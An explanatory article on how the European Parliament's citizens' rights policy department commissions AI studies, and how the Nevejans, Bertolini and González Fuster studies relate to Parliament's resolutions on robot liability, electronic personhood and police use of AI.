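# The European Parliament's Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and its studies on artificial intelligence

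## What the department is, how it orders a study, and how it was reorganised in 2025

The European Parliament is the directly elected assembly of the European Union. It passes EU laws together with the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, and in most fields it can act only on a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. Its 720 members do their detailed work in committees, supported by a permanent staff that provides research, among other things. The Policy Department for Citizens' Rights and Constitutional Affairs was one of the offices that provided this research. It served several committees, including those on legal affairs (JURI), on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE) and on constitutional affairs (AFCO). Parliament split the office in early 2025, and the work for these three committees now belongs to the Policy Department for Justice,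 Civil Liberties and Institutional Affairs. From 2016 on, the office and its successor ordered a series of studies on artificial intelligence: Nathalie Nevejans's on robots in 2016, Andrea Bertolini's on civil liability in 2020, one on biometrics in 2021, and several more on liability and on copyright in 2025.

A policy department is a unit of staff that writes or commissions research when a committee asks for it. According to the European Parliament's *Policy departments and other sources of expertise available to committees*, the President, the Secretary-General and the delegations to other countries' parliaments can also ask. The research ranges from short notes on recent events to full studies, and staff also draft speaking points and organise workshops. Outside authors, mostly law professors, wrote the best-known AI studies.

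### From a committee's request to a published study

Members choose the question a study addresses. Each political group in a committee has a coordinator who speaks for it, and *A Guide to the Work of EP Committees*, published by AALEP, an association of Brussels lobbyists, lists preparing studies among the practical matters that coordinators settle, along with hearings and dividing reports between the groups. JURI's coordinators do this yearly. On 4 November 2025 they opened the call for proposals for studies, workshops and other expertise under the Annual Research Programme 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025) of the committee's December meeting.

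The full committee may then endorse its coordinators' recommendations. LIBE did so on 5 June 2023 under what was then Rule 214, as the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2023) show. Coordinators meet in private, and in JURI the chair also announced their decisions in a closed part of the meeting. The minutes, published later, give the decisions without the discussion. An outsider can learn that JURI opened a call for studies, but not which member wanted which study or what the groups turned down.

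Once the coordinators have decided, officials write the terms of the order, find an author and oversee the work. They must follow the EU's Financial Regulation and its procurement rules, as members recalled in the European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026), the resolution by which they signed off Parliament's accounts for 2024. They usually use a framework contract, for which Parliament advertises a whole field of research once, signs up contractors, and then orders individual papers from them without a new public tender each time. Research Professional News (2013) carried one such call, for research on justice and home affairs, which is LIBE's field. One of its five lots covered police and judicial cooperation in criminal matters together with data protection, and a study of police algorithms would fit there. The contract for the women's rights committee provides for ad hoc briefings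 and studies to a fixed deadline, according to *Multiple framework service contract for the Provision of external expertise* by WIFO, an economic research institute in Vienna.

The most candid public account of what officials look for in an author comes from a sister department, which covers budgetary affairs. Its research administrator, Alexandre Mathis, gave an interview in 2019 to INOMICS, a careers site for economists, published as *Opportunity to Provide Expertise at the European Parliament*. Mathis explained that the experts come from universities, think tanks and consulting firms, and keep their own jobs. They should be authorities in their field and "free from any conflict of interest", able to explain complicated things simply on paper and in person, and able to draw policy recommendations from their analysis. Because recommendations are required, a professor who has spent years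 on a theory of liability will naturally recommend it, and a committee that orders only one study won't get a competing theory. If the citizens' rights department chose its authors in the same way, and there is no obvious reason to think otherwise, its studies are better read as expert argument than as surveys of expert opinion.

How staff check for conflicts of interest is harder to establish. The European Parliament's *Data Protection Notice* on procurement and the selection of experts is a general privacy statement about the personal data Parliament handles when it awards and manages contracts. It does not cover experts' independence. Parliament's public description of the policy departments contains no test for conflicts of interest, such as those of an academic who also advises a technology company. It also contains no price limit for a single study, no terms of reference from past orders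 and no list of authors whom staff considered but did not choose. Parliament's yearly report on the contracts it has awarded makes some of the spending public, but not the reasons for choosing one author over another.

Once the author delivers the study, the department publishes it on Parliament's Think Tank website. The study lists the department and the committee that asked for it, and includes a standard disclaimer that the opinions are the author's own and do not necessarily represent Parliament's official position. Readers who skip the disclaimer can easily mistake the author's proposals for Parliament's.

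Authors then generally present their work to the committee, where members can question them. In February 2021 Federico Fabbrini, a professor of EU law, presented a study to AFCO by video link, and nine members besides the acting chair joined the discussion, according to the committee's minutes (European Parliament, 2021). Members have no duty to follow a study's advice or to explain why they have not.

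### How one department became two

The department's older name, still common in citations, is "Policy Department C". The department was one of several lettered ones in the Directorate-General for Internal Policies, the part of Parliament's staff that supported most committees. The European Parliament's (2009) catalogue of the department's publications from 2004 to 2009 lists five client committees: AFCO, LIBE, JURI, and the committees on petitions (PETI) and on women's rights and gender equality (FEMM).

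The reorganisation was meant to help Parliament scrutinise the Commission's proposals, and had little to do with AI or this department in particular. Parliament has about 8,000 staff and the Commission more than 32,000. In Pavese's *Parliament restructures, to better negotiate with Commission and Council* (2024), officials say this left them unable to analyse the Commission's proposals all the way through, and that the Commission often got its initiatives past them unnoticed. Their remedy was to specialise. In September 2024 the Bureau, which consists of Parliament's President and vice-presidents and runs the administration, decided to split the old directorate-general into four, according to the European Parliament's *Report on Budgetary and Financial Management* (2025). Pavese instead says the Conference of Presidents, made up of the leaders of the political groups, approved the change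 on 17 September. Parliament promised to manage it within its existing posts and budget.

One of the four is the Directorate-General for Citizens' Rights, Justice and Institutional Affairs, or IUST. The EU Publications Office's *EU Whoiswho* (2025), an official directory dated 10 November 2025, shows two directorates inside it, each with its own policy department alongside the secretariats of the committees it serves:

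- The Policy Department for Justice, Civil Liberties and Institutional Affairs works for LIBE, JURI and AFCO, and for a special committee on the European Democracy Shield, an EU plan against foreign interference and disinformation.
- The Policy Department for Citizens, Equality and Culture works for PETI, FEMM and the committee on culture and education (CULT).

So Parliament divided the old department. Three of the five committees in the 2009 catalogue stayed together, and the other two moved to the second department, which also took on the culture committee from elsewhere. The new name did not appear on every publication at once. In *Senaste dokumenten*, a Swedish-language list of JURI's latest documents, a copyright study of 2 December 2025 has the new name, while the entry next to it, on international child abduction, still has the old one. The department name on an AI study's cover is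 therefore only a rough guide to its date.

### EPRS, STOA and the other departments

Several other offices in Parliament also study AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is a separate directorate-general. Its Members' Research Service, which has a unit for digital policies, publishes on all the main EU policies and, according to the European Parliament's *Sources*, prepares confidential briefings for individual members. Policy departments work for whole committees and do not offer this in the same way. Another part of EPRS assesses the likely effects of proposed laws, evaluates existing ones, and estimates "European added value", meaning what the Union would gain by acting or lose by doing nothing. That part also includes the unit that serves STOA, Parliament's panel for science and technology assessment, whose 27 members guide its studies of new technologies.

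| Office | Works for | Who writes | Likely share of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy department for LIBE, JURI and AFCO | Committees | Staff and outside experts | Liability, copyright, policing, biometrics, fundamental rights |
| Policy department for PETI, FEMM and CULT | Committees | Staff and outside experts | Equality, education, culture and media |
| Policy departments for economy and industry | Committees, among them internal market and industry | Staff and outside experts | Product rules, consumers, research, competitiveness |
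| External policies unit | Foreign affairs, defence, trade, human rights | Staff and outside experts | Military use, trade, human rights abroad |
| EPRS | Individual members and committees | Staff and outside experts | Overviews of legislation, costs and benefits |
| STOA | Its panel of 27 members | Mostly outside experts | Long-term and technical questions |

The last column follows from the committees' remits, but the divisions are not strict. EPRS buys outside research under its own framework contracts. One of these, which Parliament shares with other institutions, has nine lots and an estimated value of €5.7 million before VAT, according to *External Expertise for Ex-ante Impact Assessment, Ex-post Evaluation, Estimating European Added Value* in TED, the EU's journal of public tenders. A copy of the notice on the British government's trade site, *External expertise for ex ante impact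 assessment ex post evaluation*, shows that one lot covers constitutional and legal affairs, civil liberties, justice and home affairs, which are almost exactly the subjects handled by the department for LIBE, JURI and AFCO. STOA has its own contract, according to DevelopmentAid's *Multiple Framework Service Contract for the Provision of External Expertise*. On foreign policy, CASE's *Multiple framework contract to provide foreign policy expertise* lists human rights and new technologies among the subjects of one lot. Members who want advice on facial recognition, for instance, can therefore get it from three or four places within Parliament. When Parliament later adopts something that resembles one study, another office may have supplied the same idea.

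AFCO has a small part in this work. JURI and LIBE requested the AI studies that drew attention. No AFCO request of comparable importance has been found, although the committee may well have ordered shorter papers that touch on AI in elections or public administration.

### What a study can feed into

A study has no legal effect. Any influence it has comes through the texts that Parliament adopts, which differ considerably in legal force. File numbers help to tell these texts apart.

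An own-initiative report (INI) deals with a subject that Parliament chose itself. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the report, the committee amends it, and it becomes a non-binding resolution once the full Parliament adopts it. Because Parliament alone controls the wording, a study's ideas can enter the resolution almost unchanged.

A legislative initiative report (INL) goes further by asking the Commission to propose a law, which Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament to do by a majority of all its members. The Commission may decline but must give reasons. The request normally sets out the law's content and the treaty article it should rest on, so legal advice matters more here. On 3 December 2025, JURI voted 23 to 0 for an opinion on the legal basis of one such request, about AI and algorithmic management at work, according to Parliament's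 minutes. The minutes also use the term "own-initiative report" for this request, adding "with recommendations to the Commission".

In the remaining route, the Commission proposes a law under the ordinary legislative procedure (COD). Parliament then adopts a position with amendments and negotiates with the Council until both accept the same text. A sentence from a study can become binding law this way, or it can be dropped in the negotiations. If it survives, the Council or the Commission may have wanted it for reasons of their own, so a study's influence is hardest to trace in binding laws, the texts that matter most.

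### Fault-based and strict liability

Much of JURI's work on AI concerns civil liability, the rules on who must pay when someone suffers harm. Suppose a cleaning robot in a railway station trips a passenger, who breaks a wrist. Under fault-based liability, the passenger must prove that someone acted wrongly, such as an operator who skipped maintenance or a programmer who ignored a known error, and that this caused the fall. Under strict liability, the passenger must still prove the injury and that the robot caused it, but the party named in the law pays even if nobody was careless.

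The argument for strict liability in AI cases is largely about proof. Several firms may have supplied the hardware, software and data, and an injured passenger cannot inspect any of them. If nobody can reconstruct why the robot turned left, the victim gets no compensation under a fault rule. A company that knows it will have to pay can buy insurance and include the cost in its prices. But strict liability makes a careful operator pay for an accident just as a careless one does, and small firms might drop a useful product because they cannot afford the premiums. A strict rule for AI alone also needs a workable definition of AI, because it would treat a passenger injured by an AI robot differently from one who suffers the same injury tripping over an ordinary cleaning machine.

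A legislature can take a middle position by keeping the fault rule but reversing the burden of proof, so that the operator has to show that it took proper care. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, another middle position, the injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was at fault but must prove that the product was defective. This can be nearly as difficult when software learns or changes after the sale. A legislature that chooses a strict rule still has to decide who should pay: the manufacturer, the owner, the operator or, as some members of Parliament suggested in 2017, the robot itself.

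## Robots, legal personhood and civil liability, 2016 to 2020

JURI began its work on robots in January 2015 by setting up a working group that included members of the industry, internal market and employment committees. On 31 May 2016 JURI's rapporteur, the Luxembourg socialist Mady Delvaux, presented her draft *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016). She asked the Commission to propose a law and suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons". Nathalie Nevejans, a law scholar at the Université d'Artois in France, finished a study for JURI that October. The committee adopted Delvaux's report on 12 January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, and the full Parliament passed its resolution on 16 February.

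The draft cannot have drawn on the study, because Nevejans wrote it as a commentary on the draft, often paragraph by paragraph. The later texts could have drawn on the study. The first 132 committee amendments, in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), are dated 26 October 2016, the month Nevejans finished the study.

### Nevejans on definitions, liability and ethics

Delvaux wanted a common European definition of "smart autonomous robots". Such a robot would have a physical body, gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, and adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, but it would not have to be able to learn. Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, agreed that a law would need a definition but pointed out that this one excluded machines the draft itself discussed. Surgeons steer the Da Vinci surgical robot remotely, and pilots on the ground fly most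 drones, so these machines are not really autonomous.

She also wanted to drop the word "smart" because she thought it might frighten Western readers raised on the Golem and similar tales, and lead buyers to expect a machine that thinks. She offered no survey evidence for this. Her objection to the draft's use of Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics was stronger. Delvaux had written that, until robots become self-aware, the Laws must apply to designers, producers and operators. But Asimov deliberately made the Laws vague to help his plots, and addressed them to the robots, so they are of little use as duties for engineers.

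On liability, Delvaux proposed strict liability as the rule. Nevejans thought this "very interesting" but saw that it did not settle who pays. She went through the candidates:

- the programmer of the application that caused the damage, if the robot runs open-source software that buyers can extend
- the designer or producer, if the damage goes back to an error in design or production
- the user or owner, if the damage happens in use or while the robot is still learning
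- the firm that hires the robot out, if it has passed through several shops and nobody can tell which of them taught it the harmful behaviour

Her most practical warning was about special rules for autonomous robots alone. Each side in a lawsuit would argue for whichever regime suited it, and the court would need an expert to classify the machine before it could consider the accident. She suggested that one set of rules for all robots might be better.

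Nevejans proposed nine ethical principles, most based on human dignity and other rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They include a right to refuse care from a robot and protection against machines that simulate emotion. A robot should normally obey a person, after warning them of any danger, but should refuse if the order could endanger someone else. She was doubtful about the draft's own Charter on Robotics, which combined a voluntary code for engineers, a code for research ethics committees and "licences" for designers and users. A licence binds people only through a contract. She expected the combination to confuse anyone interpreting it, but Parliament kept it.

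### The argument over electronic persons

Her longest argument is against electronic personhood. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The law treats something as a person either because it resembles a human being, which is the argument some people make for animals, or as a useful fiction, as with companies.
2. Resemblance cannot be the reason here, since Delvaux's draft did not depend on robots being conscious.
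3. The fiction works for companies because human beings act on their behalf. If a human also stands behind the robot, the new status is an elaborate way of achieving nothing. If no human does, a machine without a will of its own has to act in law, which Nevejans considered impossible then and for a long time to come.
4. The purpose is to compensate victims, and insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would do that far better.
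5. A person has rights as well as duties. A farm robot might demand leave, or a care robot a salary, and nobody would buy such machines.
6. Calling a tool a person blurs the line between humans and things, and might revive the fear of artificial beings.

The case for personhood is stronger than this list suggests, and Delvaux's draft contains most of it. In the example of the station passenger whom the cleaning robot tripped, the manufacturer, the programmer and the station operator would all have paid into a fund tied to the robot's registration number. The passenger would claim against the robot and the fund would pay, so nobody would have to establish which firm's work caused the fall. The firms would benefit too, because the draft would have limited their liability for property damage to what the fund held. As a legal person, the robot could own the fund and be sued. A company can already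 do both, although it feels nothing, and the legislature decides which rights it has.

Nevejans's fifth step is a weak objection to this version. Legal personhood does not entitle companies to holidays, and a law could give robots only the capacity to hold money. The third step also needs more support, because every company has humans behind it, and separate legal personhood is still useful for keeping the company's assets apart from those of its owners.

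But the fourth step is persuasive. An insurer or a fund can pay the passenger directly, without anyone treating the robot as a person. Once that money exists, personhood can mainly add a limit on what the firms owe. If the fund is too small, the victim bears the rest of the loss instead of the firm that could have built a safer machine. Delvaux's draft partly addressed this problem by excluding injuries to people from the limit. But the more fully a law protects victims in this way, the less useful the robot's separate status becomes.

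### What Parliament adopted in February 2017

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) kept electronic persons as the last of six options that the Commission should "explore, analyse and consider". Under this option, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might in the long run have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament asked the Commission to study this idea alongside compulsory insurance and compensation funds, but not to propose a law creating electronic persons.

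A comparison of the draft with the resolution shows which of Nevejans's criticisms the final wording met.

| Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Nevejans, October 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks of "robots' liability" | Ban the phrase | "Civil liability for damage caused by robots" in the main text |
| Rules on how a machine can be held responsible | Only a human can be liable | Responsibility lies with a human "at least at the present stage" |
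| Electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations" | No rights, no such status | Status kept as a long-run option, reference to rights removed |
| Robots may receive payment for their services | Absurd | Removed |
| Refers to robots becoming self-aware | Wrong to mention it | Removed |
| Asimov's Laws apply to designers | A misreading | Kept |
| "Smart robots" | Drop "smart" | Kept |

The matches make it plausible that members or their staff used the study, but they do not prove it. Critics elsewhere in Parliament disliked the same passages, and members could have written the amendments without expert advice. The resolution does not cite Nevejans. The only study in its opening citations is one on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, commissioned by STOA. That citation does not appear in the committee's text, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*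 (Delvaux (2017)), so someone added it between the committee stage and the final vote. The resolution also credits STOA's staff with help on the Charter on Robotics. Parliament's press office did link to Nevejans's study in its release on the vote, of which an Estonian version survives (European Parliament (2017)).

The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), the Polish edition of the proceedings, records the debate on 15 February. Delvaux began by assuring members that robots are not human and that nobody meant to treat them as such. She also thanked the STOA team in particular. Dita Charanzová, speaking for the internal market committee, nevertheless called electronic persons "pure science fiction". Kaja Kallas, for the industry committee, objected to both electronic persons and strict liability, arguing that they would shift all the responsibility onto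 robots or manufacturers and leave users with none.

The resolution also softened the draft's position on liability. Delvaux had made strict liability the rule, but Parliament asked the Commission to choose between it and a "risk management approach", which focuses on the person able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects. Nevejans had not asked for this change.

Sources differ on the final vote count. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* both give 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an entry in its legislative database, gives 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Both figures exceed the required majority, which was 376 at the time. Delvaux, the rapporteur, was still unhappy with the result. According to Agence Europe, she blamed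 a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate after members voted down the passage on a basic income. Members kept the more unusual proposal, on electronic persons.

Commissioner Carlos Moedas made few commitments, telling members that several EU safety laws already covered robots and that the Commission was consulting on liability and evaluating the Product Liability Directive.

### The open letter of 2018

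In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics from 14 countries published an open letter asking the Commission to reject electronic personhood. Nevejans, who had written Parliament's study, was one of the letter's organisers and was now publicly campaigning against an option that Parliament had kept.

In the letter, the signatories first disputed personhood supporters' assumption that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a self-learning robot. They said it came from an inflated view of what robots could do, based on science fiction and sensational press reports. They then objected to each possible legal model, arguing that robots would acquire human rights if they were persons in the way humans are, and would need humans to represent and direct them if they were persons in the way companies are. They also considered the trust, a model the 2016 study had not discussed,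 in which one person manages assets for the benefit of another. They argued that this would be complicated and that a human trustee would still be ultimately responsible.

The letter has the same gap as the study. It shows that there must be a human behind the robot, which supporters of a robot fund could accept, but it deals less with whether a separate pool of assets would be useful. In November 2019 an expert group advising the Commission still sided with the signatories, concluding that liability law did not need to give autonomous systems a legal personality.

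### Bertolini's risk management approach

JURI returned to liability in 2020 and ordered a study from Andrea Bertolini, a private-law scholar at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa. Parliament published *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* that July. Bertolini had worked on RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project. Its 2014 guidelines, which Nevejans cites, had recommended managing risk in this way. The phrase in the 2017 resolution probably comes from those guidelines. If so, Parliament had the idea three years before it ordered this study.

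Bertolini argued that "artificial intelligence" is too broad a term to base a liability law on. A definition wide enough for a driverless car, a diagnostic program and a trading algorithm covers products whose accidents have almost nothing in common. The law already has different rules for drivers, doctors and financial advisers, and the use of software in all three fields is no reason to merge them. Bertolini wanted the EU to legislate for one class of technology at a time, where the existing rules fail. The drawbacks are that this approach requires more laws and that some new products would fit none of them for a while.

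Bertolini argued that a machine, however autonomous, is a thing made by people, and that nothing in its nature entitles it to legal personhood. A legislature might still find it useful to give some class of systems a company-like status, for example to separate assets or limit liability, and would have to judge this case by case. Nevejans had also regarded robots as things, but Bertolini took the comparison with companies more seriously. This seems the better view, even if a suitable case may never turn up.

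Under the risk management approach, the legislature makes one party strictly liable to the victim: the one best placed to identify a risk, reduce it, and spread its cost through insurance or prices. The victim has to sue only that party, which can then recover money from others in the chain through its contracts or a second lawsuit. Bertolini argues that safety rules already push firms to make products safe, so liability law should focus on compensating victims. The Product Liability Directive does this badly, because proving a defect in a complex product can cost more than the claim is worth.

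The study applies the rule to industrial robots, drones, automated driving, and medical robots and diagnostic systems. Industrial robots and drones are the easier cases, because accident insurance generally covers injured workers and many member states already make the operator of an aircraft strictly liable for damage on the ground. With cars, the driver's or owner's liability increasingly overlaps with the manufacturer's as software takes over the driving, and a victim can be caught in a dispute between them.

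The medical case illustrates the method. Suppose a hospital program that reads scans misses a tumour, the doctor accepts the result, and the patient starts treatment eight months late. Under ordinary rules, the patient can sue the doctor, but must show that a careful doctor would have overruled the program. The patient can also sue the manufacturer, but must prove a defect. The doctor also risks blame for rejecting a correct result.

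Under the risk management approach, the hospital is liable to the patient because it chose the program, trains the staff who use it, and can insure against the program's mistakes. The patient does not have to prove that anyone was negligent, and the doctor is no longer the obvious person to sue. The hospital compensates the patient, then seeks reimbursement from the manufacturer if the program caused the harm. If this happens often, the hospital will buy a different program or demand a lower price.

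The patient still has to show that the missed diagnosis caused harm, which means showing that treatment eight months earlier would have helped. That is often the hardest question in medical cases. The approach also depends on the chosen party being solvent or insured, because it directs the victim to claim from that party alone.

### Voss's draft and the resolution of October 2020

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat and the rapporteur, presented a draft on AI liability on 4 May 2020, two months before Bertolini's study came out. The rapporteur's draft had also come before the study in 2016. Voss attached the text of a complete regulation, and Parliament adopted an amended version on 20 October by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

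| | Bertolini, July 2020 | Voss's draft, May 2020 | Resolution, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Separate rules for each class of technology | One regulation for all AI | One regulation for all AI |
| Who pays | The party best placed to manage the risk | The "deployer", who decides on the system's use, controls its risk and benefits from it | The operator, including a "backend" operator who supplies data or support and has a degree of control |
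| Strict liability | For the chosen party in each class | For systems on a high-risk list | For systems on a high-risk list |
| Other systems | Existing rules where they work | Fault-based, with fault presumed | Fault-based, but the operator must prove it took care |
| Cap for death or injury | No single figure | €10 million | €2 million |
| Cap for damage to property | No single figure | €2 million | €1 million |
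| Personhood | Not by nature, conceivable as a legal tool | None | None |

Bertolini's study is based on the principle that whoever controls a risk should pay for it, which was not new in this file. Parliament had included a similar principle in its 2017 resolution, and the Commission's expert group had centred its 2019 report on operators, distinguishing between frontend and backend ones.

Contrary to Bertolini's advice, Parliament wanted one law for everything called AI, with a list to separate dangerous systems from the rest. Voss's draft named those systems, among them drones, highly automated vehicles and autonomous machines for cleaning public places, so the passenger in the station would have had a strict liability claim. The adopted text left the list to the Commission, which was to make it exhaustive and keep it up to date with the help of a new committee, according to The Nomad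 Today's *EU Parliament recommends stricter liability rules for AI operators*. The passenger would have a strict liability claim only if the list included station robots. Otherwise, the operator could avoid liability by proving that it had taken care.

Parliament also made several operators jointly liable, whereas Bertolini wanted only one to be. This matters less to the passenger, who could claim the whole sum from any one of them, than to the operators, who would each have to insure against the same accident. Bertolini hoped to avoid that kind of duplication.

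The lower caps favoured operators and insurers. They limited the total compensation for a single accident, so a driverless bus that injured thirty people could quickly exhaust the €2 million. A cap that applies only to AI also comes close to breaking a principle Parliament insisted on in 2017, that a victim's compensation, except for property damage, should not be reduced merely because a machine caused the harm.

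Electronic personhood had disappeared by the time of the proposed regulation, which stated that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". Voss's draft had already taken this position in May. Nevejans's view had prevailed by then, but it is impossible to tell how much her study contributed, because the open letter and the expert group came after it and may also have had an influence.

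In 2019 EPRS also published an assessment of what the EU loses by leaving liability and insurance for robots and AI to national laws. In September 2020, between Voss's draft and the vote, it published a European added value assessment of a common liability regime. This put the gain by 2030 at €54.8 billion from faster research and development alone, and at nearly €500 billion with effects such as fewer accidents. Such estimates depend heavily on how far clearer law is assumed to speed up investment. The estimates gave members an economic argument for acting at EU level, which neither Nevejans nor Bertolini had tried to quantify.

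According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, Parliament's main request in 2020 was strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The Commission left this out of the AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022, which would instead have made it easier for victims to prove fault.

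## Policing, biometrics and the AI Act, 2020 to 2024

While JURI worked on who should pay for accidents, LIBE examined the use of AI by police, courts and border guards, where an error can lead to someone being arrested or refused travel. On 20 February 2020 the committee heard experts on facial recognition, risk assessment and predictive policing, as Wahl reported in *EP LIBE* (2020). The committee's first rapporteur, the Romanian socialist Tudor Ciuhodaru, had a draft own-initiative report ready by 8 June. It called for a moratorium on facial recognition by law enforcement and for compulsory assessments of the effect on fundamental rights. Gloria González Fuster, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, finished LIBE's study in July, after the rapporteur's draft, as had happened with both JURI studies.

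### The uses González Fuster mapped

González Fuster's *Artificial Intelligence and Law Enforcement* (2020) treated AI broadly, as a combination of data, algorithms and computing power, so it could include older scoring tools that nobody had called AI when police bought them. It sorted police uses of AI into four fields.

Predictive policing software forecasts where and when crimes will happen, who will commit them, who resembles past offenders, or who will become a victim. London's Metropolitan Police has run one such tool, the Gangs Violence Matrix, since 2012. It grades people, including minors, as red, amber or green according to the harm they might do or suffer. According to Amnesty International, the police refused to explain how they calculated the scores. The British data protection authority took enforcement action in 2018, and the police later removed many names from the matrix.

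Facial recognition was the most disputed field. In 2019 the High Court of England and Wales found that South Wales Police had acted lawfully in comparing live camera images with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in August 2020, a month after González Fuster finished her study. She also discussed Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs from social networks and lets police search them for a face.

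Police in Durham, England, used an algorithm's rating of a suspect's risk of reoffending as one factor in custody decisions. The algorithm originally drew on a private company's consumer profiles. European judges rarely used such tools in criminal trials at the time.

González Fuster examined border control in most detail, through the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU was building to screen travellers who need no visa. Applicants enter their data online, and software compares it with police and migration databases, a watchlist, and "risk indicators" that can combine age, sex, nationality, home town, education and occupation. If an indicator matches, a national official must assess the person individually and may not refuse authorisation on that ground alone. The law forbids indicators based on race or religion, but she pointed out that education and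 occupation remain available, so the system could still discriminate.

Airline passenger records raised a similar problem, because governments search every passenger's data without prior suspicion. She noted that a Belgian challenge was pending at the EU's Court of Justice. In June 2022 the Court upheld the system within narrow limits and ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review.

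### The rights at stake and the gaps in data protection law

González Fuster assessed these uses against the rights to privacy and data protection, freedom of expression and assembly, non-discrimination, the right to a remedy and a fair trial, and the rights of the child. A single use can affect several of these at once. If police records reflect years of heavier patrols in one district, software trained on them will recommend more patrols there, and the new arrests will seem to confirm the forecast. A resident stopped as a result may never learn that the software played a part, and so have little to challenge in court.

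She used a Dutch judgment of February 2020 as an example. The government had linked tax, benefit, housing and other records to flag people for fraud checks. The court in The Hague found that the legislation did not disclose how the risk model worked or which facts raised someone's score. People could not defend themselves against the result, and the court held that the scheme breached the right to private life.

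Her main legal argument concerns the limits of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many participants in the AI debate treated as the safeguard. The GDPR generally does not cover police when they process data to prevent or prosecute crime. That processing falls under a separate Law Enforcement Directive, whose protections are similar but not equal. Even where the GDPR applies, Article 23 lets governments restrict the rights it grants if they do so to fight crime. Those rights include the one in Article 22 on fully automated decisions, and lawyers already disagree about what that article requires. There was no official overview of the national restrictions.

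Individuals have difficulty relying on data protection law in the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS). Four different data protection laws can apply to the system, depending on which office handles the data and why. Applicants receive a notice of their rights to see and correct their data, but the ETIAS rules don't require it to mention the right to object to profiling.

For so critical a study, the recommendations are restrained. González Fuster asked the EU to:

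- examine the gaps in data protection law, including national exemptions
- design rules for police and courts from the start, instead of writing general rules and exempting them later
- consider special rules for practices such as live facial recognition
- separate ethical guidelines from legally binding rights
- open EU-funded AI research to more scrutiny
- watch what happened to data gathered during the Covid-19 pandemic

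She reported other people's calls for a moratorium on facial recognition but did not make one of her own.

### The resolution of October 2021

By 2021 the Bulgarian socialist Petar Vitanov was rapporteur. LIBE adopted the report on 29 June by 36 votes to 24, with 6 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs concerned about use of artificial intelligence by police and judicial authorities*. The full Parliament adopted it on 6 October by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's files.

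The European Parliament's resolution, *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), cites the February 2020 hearing and a LIBE visit to the United States that month, but not González Fuster. Some of its content nevertheless matches her work. Parliament undertook to study how the Law Enforcement Directive works in practice, and asked the EU's data protection bodies and its Fundamental Rights Agency for the guidance on police AI that she had found missing. Both were concerned about EU-funded research, but she had asked for transparency, while Parliament wanted the Commission to stop funding biometric projects likely to lead to mass surveillance.

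Members called existing data protection standards the foundation for future AI rules, although González Fuster had warned against assuming those standards were strong enough. They also relied on the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group, which she had criticised at length for blurring ethics and law.

The prohibitions go well beyond her study. Parliament opposed using AI to predict the behaviour of individuals or groups from past conduct, group membership or location. It wanted bans on private face databases such as Clearview's, large-scale scoring of citizens, and biometric processing by police that leads to mass surveillance in public places. It also asked for a moratorium on using facial recognition to identify people, except crime victims, until the technology met conditions on accuracy, bias, legal safeguards and proven need.

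One reason members gave is statistical. Suppose a station camera scans 100,000 faces a day, ten of which belong to wanted people, and the software wrongly flags one innocent face in a thousand. Police will receive about a hundred false alarms and at most ten correct ones, so most of the people they stop will be innocent despite the low error rate.

The evidence on predictive policing is weaker. Police in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had told LIBE's delegation that they gave up such programmes because they were ineffective and discriminatory, and turned to community policing. The resolution states that crime fell as a result, a causal claim based on the two departments' accounts, although the same paragraph criticises the software for finding correlations without causes.

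### The case for police use

All but seven members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) voted against, while the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the Greens voted unanimously in favour, as Rogal (2021) reported in *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance*. Before the final vote, Parliament rejected EPP members' amendments to remove the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, according to Mangin in *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police*. The Belgian EPP member Tom Vandenkendelaere argued that it was too easy to demand bans without considering what police face. The Commissioner for home affairs, Ylva Johansson, called AI a necessary tool and credited digital technology with the quick arrest of the suspected killers of the Dutch journalist Peter R. de Vries.

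The Dutch EPP member Jeroen Lenaers had set out the fullest version of this argument in July 2020. Parltrack's *39 Amendments of Jeroen LENAERS related to 2020/2016(INI)* (2020) shows that he wanted to replace the moratorium with conditions. He argued that police already used facial recognition successfully to search databases of suspects and to identify victims of trafficking and child abuse. He also wanted more money and training for authorities that could not yet use AI.

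Most of his examples involve comparing a particular photograph with a database after a crime. They offer little support for scanning everyone who walks through a station, so they barely weaken the case for the proposed ban on mass surveillance. They are a good objection to the moratorium, however, because it would also have stopped police from searching for a suspect in this way.

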